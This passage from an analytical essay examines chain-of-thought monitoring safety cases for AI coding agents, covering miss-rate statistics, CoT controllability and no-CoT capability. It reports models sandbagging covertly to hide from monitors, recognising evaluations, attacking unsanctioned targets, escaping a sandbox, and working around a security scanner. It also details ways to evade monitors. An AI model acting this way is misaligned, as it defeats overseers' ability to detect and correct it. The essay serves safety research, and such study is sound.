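Lowering the bound from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many runs, each of which needs a working copy of the company's systems. A single miss in 300 runs would raise the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%. *n* counts only the runs in which the sabotage succeeded, so if the agent succeeded in 60 of 300 runs, the bound is about 4.9%, even if the monitor caught all 60.

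The entry for three runs is realistic. In its evaluations of outcome properties, OpenAI treats a result as too unreliable to report if it has fewer than three positive runs. That minimum is sensible for plotting a trend, but three catches out of three would support almost no claim about a miss rate.

The weak point is the assumption that runs are independent. Researchers commonly run each task several times, since building a new task takes far more work than repeating an old one. Suppose they run 50 tasks three times each. If all 150 runs are independent, a clean record gives a bound of about 2.0%. If the three runs of a task always come out the same way, there are in effect only 50 observations, and the bound is about 5.8%. A developer with a stated limit of 5% could claim to have met it under the first assumption but not under the second.

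The right bound probably lies in between. If *ρ* is the correlation between samples of the same task, three samples per task give 150/(1 + 2*ρ*) effective runs. A correlation of 0.5 gives 75 effective runs and a bound of about 3.9%. But *ρ* can't be estimated from a clean record, because every sample of every task has the same result. Without other evidence, the cautious choice is the larger of the two bounds.

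Even at a true miss rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts goes undetected is about 63%.

### Controllability as an indirect test

A developer can also consider the model's CoT controllability, which OpenAI measured in early 2026 with a set of tasks called CoT-Control. An ideal test would check whether models that pursue harmful goals on their own could write reasoning that evades a monitor. Such a model's incentives are hard to reproduce, so OpenAI instead used ordinary instructions about the text of the reasoning.

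The 13 models in that study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it, so they had not misunderstood the instructions. Larger models scored somewhat higher, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning lowered the scores. One small open-weight model's score fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts also raised them, but the gains carried over poorly to new types of instruction. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time, and committed to reporting controllability for future frontier models as an early warning.

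Astra's scores, published in September, are much higher. When OpenAI looked at chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it found that GPT-5.5 had followed the instruction in 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. OpenAI compares chains of thought of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) evaluated Astra separately and found that it complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's cover only one range of lengths, but both show a large rise. UK AISI also found that control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning. It did not test whether Astra can evade a monitor.

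The earlier relation with training has also reversed. Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on the reasoning, and it doesn't think an architecture change is responsible. As this control increased, so did the model's no-CoT capability, meaning what it can do when it cannot write any reasoning.

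A low score does not prove that a model can't hide things, and it may understate the control it is supposed to measure. *The First Few Tokens Matter* points out that many of the standard instructions apply from the first word, and that some models almost always begin their reasoning the same way. Such a model can fail the test at its first word and still be able to alter what it writes later, where a plan to disable logging would appear. The paper also cites work from 2026 in which stronger prompting or a small amount of fine-tuning raised scores.

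Another problem is that the score averages over different abilities. Leaving out a word is closer to what a saboteur needs than writing in capital letters, which is a matter of style. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that those better at one task of adding or restyling text tended to be better at the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores on the two tests of leaving things out were also correlated, at 0.74. Between the two groups of tasks, the average correlation was −0.29, so models that were better at one kind of control were, if anything, slightly worse at the other.

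The link with monitorability differed in the same way on some evaluations. In one, a monitor had to work out which physics theorems a model had used. Models better at omitting a given word were harder to monitor (−0.55), while models better at adding or restyling text were easier to monitor (0.29 to 0.74). Other evaluations showed weak or mixed relationships, and with 12 models and noisy scores, none of these results establishes a cause. They are still a good reason to report separately how well a model can leave things out, as the paper recommends. Astra's increase appeared across all eight types of instruction, so the average does not hide an exception.

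The experiment by Yong and colleagues is better evidence that control can reduce monitorability, because it changed one model instead of comparing different ones. The loss remained when they compared chains of thought of similar length, so brevity doesn't fully explain it. However, the researchers do not know the mechanism, and the training may have changed more than the model's control. The retrained model became much easier to monitor when they asked it to write out what a monitor would need, and in one evaluation it was easier to monitor than the original. Side tasks that required written reasoning also remained harder to hide.

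A low controllability score is therefore supporting evidence at most in a safety case. A score like Astra's removes that support and makes the direct test more important, but it doesn't by itself show that the monitor will fail.

### Whether the agent did its best

An agent can hide its ability to evade the monitor just by deliberately getting caught, for instance by mentioning the logging service in its reasoning. It has a motive to do this if it wants the company to trust the monitor. Schulz thinks current models might already be able to sabotage most stages of a stress test, and considers this a potentially critical weakness in a safety case.

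The monitor can be relied on to notice an agent planning to underperform on the test only if the agent can't hide its reasoning, which is what the test is supposed to establish. Sandbagging matters most in an agent that can hide its reasoning, and that agent is also the most likely to hide its decision to get caught. A safety case therefore needs separate evidence on covert sandbagging, and the evidence on Astra is discouraging.

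OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on two benchmarks, WMDP (a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge) and Monorepo-Bench (an internal software benchmark). It used 400 WMDP questions and 50 Monorepo-Bench tasks, with three samples of each. A control group got the original tasks. Of the groups instructed to underperform, OpenAI told one nothing about monitoring, told another that a monitor was reading its reasoning, and told a third about the monitor and to evade it. On WMDP, both models underperformed as instructed, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%.

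OpenAI then measured how often a CoT-only monitor, looking specifically for sandbagging, flagged questions that the model had answered correctly in the control group and wrongly when sandbagging. Over 1,200 answers, the model got about 190 fewer right when sandbagging, so recall was measured on far fewer cases than the size of the test suggests. When Astra was instructed to evade the monitor, recall was below 11% on WMDP and zero on the software benchmark. Some of the wrong answers may have been honest mistakes, but that can't explain much of the low recall, because the monitor flagged nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases under the same instructions.

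These figures show Astra's ability to hide its sandbagging. On WMDP, the monitor's recall was about the same when Astra knew about the monitor but was not asked to evade it as when Astra did not know about it, so there was no sign in this test that Astra hid its sandbagging without being asked.

Adding the model's actions to what the monitor reads did not solve the problem. OpenAI also tried the first layer of its production monitoring system on the full record. On WMDP, this layer caught almost no sandbagging by either model in any condition, probably because it was not specific to sandbagging and a wrong answer alone is not suspicious. On the software benchmark, it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging when the model was not told to evade detection, and 2.1% when it was. OpenAI says it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

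In a related test, OpenAI examined whether models can manipulate their own measured monitorability. It gave them coding tasks that they can't complete honestly, with ten runs per task, and prompted them to be either more or less monitorable. It then looked at the runs in which they cheated. Recall for GPT-5.6 Sol was similar regardless of the prompt. Recall for Astra was lower when it was told to be less monitorable, but Astra seemed unable to raise its monitorability above the normal level.

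That last finding is less reassuring than it seems, because a model that wanted to mislead its developer would not need to appear unusually open during tests. It could behave normally in the test and become less open in deployment, and Astra's results suggest that it can make that change on request.

A model that holds back only in tests has to recognise them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found that Astra stated in its reasoning that it was in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the highest setting. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra falsified data labels far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, in 17 of 10,000 runs against 36 of 100. Apollo considers Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way, because the model often recognised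 the test and there was little time for testing.

In OpenAI's own simulation of ordinary coding work, evaluation awareness was less common, appearing in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even without the tasks on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. This makes it less likely that good behaviour in tests is only a response to being watched. But all these rates count only awareness that the models put into words, and a model with good control over its reasoning might recognise a test without mentioning it.

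Evaluation awareness most directly undermines tests of disinclination, where an agent may behave well because it knows it is being watched. In a test of inability, researchers openly tell the agent to sabotage something and hide it, so the agent has good reason to suspect a test. The result can still be valid if the agent does its best.

### What sandbagging does to the value of a pass

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Say a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model can evade the monitor. A model that cannot evade passes the test 95% of the time, failing now and then because the monitor makes an ordinary mistake. A model that can evade, and tries to, passes only 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model can evade, given that it passed, is

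$$
\frac{0.20 \times 0.05}{0.20 \times 0.05 + 0.80 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.01}{0.77} \approx 1.3\%
$$

A capable model might sandbag, in which case it passes 95% of the time, like a model without the ability. If it sandbags half the time, its overall chance of passing is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 50%, and the probability that a model that passes has the ability becomes 0.10/0.86, or about 12%.

| Chance that a capable model would sandbag | Chance that a capable model passes | Chance that the model can evade, given a pass |
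|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 14% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 11.6% |
| 100% | 95% | 20% |

In the bottom row the test has taught the developer nothing.

Repeating the test may not help much. Without sandbagging, a second independent pass would reduce 1.3% to about 0.07%. But if the 50% reflects uncertainty about whether the model is one that would sandbag every time, a second pass would reduce 11.6% only to about 11.1%.

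The 5% chance that a capable model trying its best would pass depends on how much help the researchers gave it. If they gave so little that such a model would still get caught often enough to pass 40% of the time, a pass would leave a 9.5% chance that the model can evade the monitor, even with no sandbagging. The result also depends on how likely the model seemed to be able to evade before the test, which is estimated from other evidence, including controllability scores. If that estimate was 60%, a pass would lower it to 7.3% without sandbagging, or to 44% if a capable model would sandbag half the time.

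The possibility of sandbagging weakens the evidence from a failed test much less than the evidence from a pass, because a model can get caught on purpose but is unlikely to evade a good monitor repeatedly by accident. If the chance that the model can evade the monitor starts at the original 20%, a failure raises it to about 83%, or 71% if a capable model would sandbag half the time.

### Proposed remedies

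Schulz suggests using fine-tuning to test a model that might sandbag in response to prompts. A model may decline to show an ability when asked, but training on correct answers changes its weights directly. He favours supervised fine-tuning, in which researchers supply the examples, over reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. A model trained with reinforcement learning could avoid the attempts that would be rewarded, and so never learn to show the ability, which is known as exploration hacking. He expects that current models cannot hide their capabilities from fine-tuning, but presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

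The method suits tests of what a model can do without its chain of thought, which is the use he mainly has in mind. It is harder to apply to tests of whether a model can hide its reasoning, because a model that does so after training on examples of concealment may already have had the ability or may have learned it from those examples.

Schulz therefore proposes measuring how quickly a model learns to encode its reasoning. Researchers would train copies of the model to do this in one domain and then in another. If the first round took much longer than the second, the model probably had to develop the ability from scratch. If both were equally quick, it probably had the ability already. The timed rounds would use supervised fine-tuning to prevent exploration hacking, and the researchers would repeat them with the domains in reverse order.

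Schulz's test depends on skill at encoding transferring between domains in this way, and nobody knows whether it does. Calibrating the test also relies on the assumption that the models used for it lack this skill to begin with. The test is designed to detect encoding, but the retrained model of Yong and colleagues often left the side task out of its reasoning instead. An agent that hides by omission could therefore appear innocent on the test.

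That retrained model suggests also running the stress test on a model that researchers already know can hide its reasoning. If the monitor catches this model too, either the monitor is unusually good or the test gives the agent too little help or reason to hide. Repeating this with several such models would give the developer a rough basis for the 5% in the Bayesian example, which is otherwise a guess. It would not show whether the developer's own model tried as hard to hide its reasoning as those models did.

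## Coverage: whether the tests include the plans that matter

Even a model that does its best in a stress test attempts only what the researchers ask of it. If they ask the coding agent to switch off the logging service, the result applies directly only to that act in one copy of the company's systems. A developer needs the coverage premise to apply the result to other harmful things the agent might attempt once deployed.

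The tests cover a harmful plan if at least one of them is as hard for the monitor as the plan would be in deployment. Let *q*(*x*) be the monitor's miss rate on a plan *x* under deployment conditions, and *q*(*t*) its miss rate on a test *t*. The tests cover *x* if

$$
q(x) \le q(t) \quad \text{for some test } t
$$

and the premise holds if this is true of all the harmful plans that could arise, apart from a small share *u*. A developer doesn't have to reproduce a plan to cover it, since a harder test will do. But only *q*(*t*) can be measured before deployment, so the claim that *q*(*x*) is no higher always needs an argument.

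*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses "coverage" differently, to mean whether a chain of thought contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. An agent could score perfectly on this measure in every test even if the tests left out the plan that matters.

### Six dimensions of coverage

Suppose the developer has one good stress test. A single coding agent, running at high reasoning effort, gets an order to disable logging during a one-hour session on the billing system. The agent knows a monitor is reading its chain of thought, and the monitor catches it nearly every time. Each plan in the right-hand column below differs from that test in only one respect.

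| Dimension | In the test | A plan outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | The agent disables logging | It leaves logging on and weakens a code check |
| Environment | A copy of the billing system | A cloud account where logging depends on a shared settings file |
| Length of the run | One hour | Three weeks of sessions, with one small change in each |
| Reasoning effort | High | Low, so that the agent writes a line or two before acting |
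| Number of cooperating agents | One | Two, each of which makes half of the change |
| Knowledge of the monitor | It knows that a monitor is reading | It has also read the monitor's instructions in the company's code |

Some of these changes may make no difference to the monitor, but the developer can't assume so. GPT-6 Astra's results show how much a narrow test can miss. OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking problems and planted decoy services that it had no permission to attack, and Astra never attacked them. OpenAI warns that this is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test used only two decoys and the problems were unusually difficult. In a simulation of 54,218 ordinary coding tasks, however, Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misbehaviour, including once for altering a safeguard on software releases and once for using a service's credentials without permission.

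A small change in the environment can matter as much as a different kind of harm. UK AISI put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and counted how often it attacked targets outside the challenge. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A tester who used only the second wording would have put the rate at 0.4% instead of 12%. These figures don't measure a monitor's success at catching the attacks.

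OpenAI acknowledges that none of the measurements in the Astra system card captures how readily its agents communicate with other agents that the same user is running in the same coding tool, although staff had noticed this behavior in internal testing. The simulation of coding tasks kept each earlier conversation fixed and had Astra produce only the final turn, so it could not show a plan that Astra built up over many turns.

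Testing every combination is impractical. Four settings for each of six dimensions give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, and at 300 successful sabotage runs each, enough to bound the miss rate at 1%, the developer would need about 1.2 million runs. Changing one dimension at a time requires only 19 combinations and 5,700 runs, but it would miss a plan that works only when two agents cooperate at low effort.

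### From routes to tests

The developer therefore has to argue for coverage from fewer tests, starting from the hazard identification that Feakins and colleagues describe. For the coding agent, one hazardous event is that the company loses its logs without noticing. The developer would then list the ways the agent could cause this and assess whether the agent would have to reason about each one in writing.

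If a route would need monitorable reasoning, the developer assigns it to a stress test and compares the two on all six dimensions. A route that needs no monitorable reasoning gets the separate argument that Schulz requires. For the one-command shutdown, if the company can't remove the agent's permission to stop the service, that argument could rest on another system that raises an alarm when logs stop arriving. If nobody knows whether a route needs written reasoning, it is safer to assume it doesn't. A route with neither a test nor an argument belongs in a hazard log, which is safety engineers' record of unresolved hazards.

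Schulz stresses that showing a model cannot carry out one dangerous action is far from a complete safety case, which has to address every relevant route to catastrophe. The list of these routes is probably the weakest part of the process. Car makers and nuclear operators can draw on standards and decades of accidents, but Feakins and colleagues say it is still unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI developer should identify, or who should decide.

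Outsiders could look for routes that the tests miss. Clymer and colleagues recommend a "risk case", in which experts argue that the system is dangerous, and this would give outsiders a reason to look. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, noting that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. A developer that rejects risk cases still needs someone other than the test designers to look for gaps.

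### OpenAI's monitorability suite

The broadest published set of tests, which OpenAI released in December 2025, has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. It contains the intervention, process and outcome-property tests described earlier. Some environments involve misbehaviour such as cheating or lying, some involve bias or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and some are neutral tasks in which the model does nothing wrong.

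OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and outputs. But monitorability was still very low in Scruples, an environment designed to test whether reasoning about sycophancy is visible.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, so a good result at high reasoning effort can't replace a test at low effort. OpenAI also trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, and found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could often match a larger one reasoning briefly while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation, or a slight loss of capability, a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between them.

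Better monitors and more reasoning by the monitor both helped, and the extra reasoning helped more when the monitor could see the chain of thought. Asking the model follow-up questions about what it had done also produced useful evidence, mostly in its new chain of thought rather than in its answers.

Monitorability did not materially decline in two large reinforcement learning runs, and it improved somewhat in the early steps. OpenAI cautioned that these were only two data points and that much larger runs might differ. Nine months later, it reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for Astra. The scale of training may not be the cause, but the earlier finding did not hold for Astra.

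The suite covers many kinds of behaviour but is weaker on the other dimensions. Each evaluation measures one aspect of the reasoning, and OpenAI says that many properties remain untested. Most of the evaluations measure how open a model is by default. Emmons and colleagues say their own default measure complements adversarial stress tests but cannot replace them, and the same is true of these evaluations.

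### Astra's results by environment

OpenAI ran the suite and three newer environments on Astra, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. It calls the conditions non-adversarial because it did nothing to change the signals Astra gave the monitor. On average, a CoT-only monitor scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Full-context monitoring was also worse on Astra at most lengths, while action-only monitoring was better.

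Results for individual environments vary much more. The table compares chains of thought of similar length and leaves out empty ones at the shorter lengths.

| Environment | Shorter chains of thought | Longer chains of thought |
|---|---|---|
| ShadeArena (hidden side tasks) | Astra slightly harder to monitor | Gap largely closes |
| Health Queries: Missing Evidence | Astra no harder to monitor | Gap largely closes |
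| Impossible Coding Tasks | Astra harder to monitor | Gap closes |
| Destructive Actions | No separate explanation given | Astra still harder to monitor |
| Health Queries: Patient Opinion | No separate explanation given | Astra still harder to monitor |

Most of the average gap comes from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs and are sometimes empty. Their brevity may be a sign that the model needs written reasoning less. The problem is different in the last two environments, where the researchers' intervention changes Astra's answers but the reason in its chain of thought looks independent of the intervention. A developer can't fix this just by having the model write more.

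An average over environments hides this. Suppose Astra matched GPT-5.6 Sol in four of six environments and scored 0.30 lower in the other two. The average gap would be 0.10, though no environment would have a gap of that size. If the coding agent's most dangerous route resembled Destructive Actions, the developer would need the result for that environment and would learn little from the other five.

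Some of the scores that went into the average also reflect faults in the tests. At longer lengths, Astra scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Impossible Coding Tasks, but only because the monitor wrongly flagged honest work by GPT-5.6 Sol that looked suspicious. In another environment, Confirmation Consent, most of the misses that OpenAI reviewed were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, for example over which file operations needed the user's approval.

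Astra's better action-only scores are similarly mixed. On Patient Opinion, its final answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced them, which is a real improvement. On ShadeArena at high reasoning effort, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully.

Comparing chains of thought of equal length helps explain the decline, but it can mislead a developer about deployment, because users choose a reasoning effort and don't directly control the length. At medium effort, Astra wrote substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol and scored lower in almost every environment. The safety case for an agent that runs at medium effort should use the medium-effort results, unless the company requires a setting that produces long reasoning.

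### Environments without a result

OpenAI reports only some of its results. It requires three positive cases in outcome-property tests and discards an intervention result when fewer than 10% of instances show a detectable effect. The breakdown by environment includes only environments where both models had reportable results at a majority of reasoning efforts.

Such rules make sense because the monitor has nothing to detect if a hint never changes the model's answer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise averages only over questions where the intervention raised the model's success rate.

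But the rules leave less evidence as models behave better. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), which applied the open part of OpenAI's suite to a diffusion-based counterpart of the Gemma language model, had no examples in the outcome-property category because the model didn't misbehave on the one available dataset. OpenAI foresaw this problem in 2025 and noted that neutral tasks would still give results, though nobody knows how well those results predict failures in real use.

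Discarding a result leaves a gap in the safety case's coverage. Suppose the coding agent cheats in 2 of 200 test runs, too few for OpenAI to report the monitor's recall. At that rate, the agent would cheat in 10,000 of a million deployment runs, and the developer would have no estimate of how many the monitor would catch. Instructing the agent to cheat would produce more cases, but they might not resemble the cheating it does unprompted. The developer would then have to argue that instructed cheating is at least as hard to detect as unprompted cheating.

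### A long-running model and its failures

The clearest example of a gap in testing involves the long-running internal model that OpenAI described in July 2026. This general-purpose model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the restricted environment meant to contain it) and then submitted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up at this point. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers and worked around a security scanner that had blocked it.

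The main change was the length of the run. A test that stopped after 30 minutes would have shown that the sandbox held. In the second case, each step could look acceptable on its own while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The model openly said in both its comments to the user and its chain of thought that it was getting around the scanner, so a CoT monitor might well have caught this. The case is therefore evidence that tests can miss important behaviour, but it provides little evidence about whether the model could deceive a monitor.

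OpenAI reports that improving the model on the evaluations it built from these failures also led to safer behaviour in actual use. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, this time with a monitor that followed the whole run. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The replays were imperfect because the model did not always attempt the same thing again.

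Tests built from incidents have a clear advantage over invented ones because the behaviour really happened. They can also reveal problems in later models. In 2026, UK AISI reported that agents in its own testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. Its simulated test of Astra, described above, drew on recently observed attacks by models on real software projects and showed that Astra would do similar things in simulation.

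However, an incident can become a test only if someone notices it. Suppose agents attempt 100 harmful plans and the company detects 80. The developer writes tests from those 80, improves the monitor and finds that it now catches 95% of them. The tests include none of the other 20 plans, which matter most to a claim about undetected sabotage because they got past the company's safeguards. Reviewers would find some of them by reading a sample of the runs that raised no alarm, but reviewers who rely on the same chain of thought as the monitor may be misled in the same way.

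Learning from incidents also requires the harm to happen first. That may be acceptable for an unwanted GitHub submission, but a developer making a safety case about catastrophic harm can't wait for an example. And if the developer trains the model on tests derived from an incident, good results on those tests no longer show how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations, so the developer would have to keep some of the tests out of training. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target the decoy test it developed for Astra after the Hugging Face incident.

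### The missing agentic tests

Independent testing could make up for some of what a developer overlooks, but for Astra it did not get far enough. UK AISI ran four non-agentic evaluations related to monitorability. They measured how well Astra solves mathematics problems without written reasoning, how well it controls its chain of thought, how legible its chain of thought is, and how often summaries of it were available. According to OpenAI, UK AISI could not complete its agentic evaluations and is therefore less sure whether Astra could get past monitors in practice.

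The missing tests would have involved work in which a coding agent could sabotage something. Short question-and-answer tasks don't cover long runs, changing environments or several agents working together. Legibility might depend on the length of a run, for instance, since UK AISI has preliminary evidence that Astra may reason less legibly in the later turns of a multi-step task.

OpenAI ran its own agentic stress tests, but it also trained the model, built the monitors and chose the tasks, so an oversight in its list of routes could affect all three. Apollo Research's outside evaluation lasted three days and examined whether Astra would deceive or sabotage, but did not test how well a monitor would detect either.

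As of 26 October 2026, no post title on AISI's blog announced an agentic monitorability test of Astra. The 28 September post on Astra's simulated attacks covers what the model does. A July post describes efforts to defeat frontier AI companies' internal monitors, but it predates Astra's release.

Without these tests, the estimate of *u* depends on the developer's own judgement, though their absence is no evidence that Astra would evade a monitor in them. A reviewer might reasonably choose a higher value. In the invented example from earlier, raising *u* from 0.05 to 0.15 would increase the chance that a harmful plan gets through from 11.4% to 20.7%, with the same test results.

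### Unforeseen plans and bounded deployments

A critic could object that no amount of testing will establish coverage, because nobody can list plans they haven't thought of. OpenAI largely concedes this when it says that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. More tests would reduce the number of unforeseen plans, but the developer would never know how many remained.

The usual reply is that a safety case only has to cover a stated setting. The company could limit the coding agent to working alone on the billing system, in two-hour sessions at high reasoning effort. Plans that need three weeks or a second agent would then fall outside that setting, so the tests wouldn't have to cover them.

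This works best for the dimensions a company can control through settings: environment, length, effort and the number of agents. It is harder to limit what an agent knows about its monitor, and harder still to limit the kinds of harm it might think of. The claim must also be limited to a particular model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, but predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. Extending the claim to a successor would therefore require fresh evidence.

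A safety case that excludes a plan because the sandbox prevents it needs evidence that the sandbox works, as well as evidence about the monitor. OpenAI's long-running model was supposed to stay in its sandbox but found a way out after an hour. Session limits are also little use if the agent can leave notes for its next session.

Narrow limits also make an agent less useful, and a general release such as Astra's allows far more variety than any test suite can represent. OpenAI says it relies mainly on the model's alignment for deployments on that scale, with monitoring as an additional layer of protection. The bounded argument suits an internal coding agent much better than a general release.

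Even there, the agent may find an unforeseen plan within the limits. The best answer to the critic is to restrict what any plan could achieve. If the agent can change only a copy of the billing script, and a person reviews the result before anyone runs it, the company can put some limit on the damage without listing every plan. This argument depends on permissions and review, so the developer can make it whether or not the monitor passed its stress test.

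## Necessity: whether harmful plans require written reasoning

A developer relying on a CoT monitor has to explain why the agent would write down anything incriminating, even for plans that the developer's tests cover. The coding agent might mention the logging service out of habit, or it might need to work out the steps in text to disable the service. Only the second explanation still applies once the agent has a reason to hide its plan.

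### Computation and rationalisation

Schulz's two-part argument relies on a distinction that Emmons, Jenner and colleagues drew in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (July 2025). They call the text CoT-as-computation when the model needs it to reach its result, and CoT-as-rationalisation when it doesn't. They argue that earlier studies in which models left out the real reason for an answer all involved rationalisation. When the task did require the text, models struggled to evade a monitor, though they could do so with enough help or training.

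Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to reason aloud from its propensity to do so, and say it is unclear how much each has contributed to the success of monitors so far. They write that when a model has no need to reason aloud, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety".

Suppose a monitor has caught 40 out of 40 attempts to disable logging because the coding agent stated each one in its chain of thought. If the agent had to write those sentences to carry out the attempts, the record is good evidence that the monitor will catch the next one. If the agent wrote them out of habit, it could stop as soon as it detects that someone is reading, and the monitor could then miss its attempts.

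### What a single pass can compute

A Transformer produces each token in one forward pass through its layers, during which it can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Adding eight numbers takes three rounds, because the model can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair. But if each operation needs the result of the one before it, eight operations take eight rounds. When the model writes down an intermediate result, it can continue from that result in another forward pass, with a new set of rounds.

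Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a measurable quantity. They treat the whole process of answering as one large circuit of simple operations and mark the points that a person could read, such as written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that doesn't pass through a readable point. For a Transformer with *L* layers, activations of *D* numbers and a text of *T* tokens, it grows roughly as

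$$
L(\log T + \log D)
$$

The upper bound grows only logarithmically with the length of the text, because the model can combine earlier tokens in pairs, as in the addition example. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The bound is only about 2.6 times as high for 27 times as many parameters.

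A developer can't use these bounds to list the acts a model can't perform without writing out its reasoning. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve certain general planning problems, but those results describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they don't show whether a model can work out how to stop one company's logging service. The model may also have memorised a method during training or found one in the company's documentation, in which case following it takes little depth.

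### Measuring no-CoT capability

Developers therefore have to test what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. In an early version of such a test, described in Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, Ryan Greenblatt had a model answer easy mathematics problems immediately and compared its success with the time the problems take a person. The result is a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes on problems that the model gets right half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends the method to 43 benchmarks in different domains.

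To find the horizon, researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results. One simple form is

$$
P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}
$$

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks. With an invented *β* of 1, a model with a 30-minute horizon would solve 80% of problems that take a person 7.5 minutes and 20% of those that take two hours. A safety case therefore can't treat every task beyond the horizon as out of reach.

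The human times are also uncertain. Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long the median participant in a mathematics competition would need, and he notes that timing real people would be better.

Schulz warns that an evaluator can underestimate or overestimate no-CoT capability. Overestimation, which he calls overshooting, happens when the evaluator blocks the chain of thought but the model can still reason elsewhere, such as in its answer to the user.

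For agents, what counts as overshooting depends on the monitor. The coding agent could record intermediate results in code comments and read them back later. A CoT-only monitor would miss that reasoning in deployment too, so the test should allow it. A full-context monitor would see the comments, so a test of whether the agent can act without any visible reasoning should exclude them. OpenAI reports that Astra's gains without a chain of thought include gains on tasks where it has no room to reason elsewhere, such as those that require it to answer immediately with a number.

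Undershooting, the opposite error, occurs when the test fails to bring out everything the model can do without readable reasoning. Schulz cites work by Pfau and colleagues in which models benefited from a chain of thought of meaningless filler tokens. The extra tokens allow more parallel computation but add little serial depth, because they carry no intermediate results back to the early layers. A test that requires an immediate answer would miss this benefit. Sandbagging can also cause undershooting, and Astra's ability to sandbag covertly makes this hard to rule out.

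Underestimating no-CoT capability is more dangerous for a safety case than overestimating it, because it leads the developer to rely on the chain of thought to reveal plans that may never appear there. Overestimating it may lead the developer to give up on a sound argument. When in doubt, an evaluator should allow filler tokens, try fine-tuning and use the higher estimate.

### What Astra can do without writing

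OpenAI reports that UK AISI measured Astra's no-CoT time horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. With *β* = 1, the longer horizon would raise the chance of solving a 30-minute problem from about 11% to 51%. UK AISI warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. If the problems or their solutions were in the training data, Astra may have remembered some answers instead of working them out. UK AISI also had limited time for testing.

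An independent estimate makes it less likely that contaminated mathematics problems explain the whole increase. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) used 37 benchmarks from the existing Think Fast suite and got a result similar to UK AISI's. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need serial reasoning, such as puzzles and chains of look-ups. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks, and the S-shaped curve fits poorly when a model gets nearly everything right.

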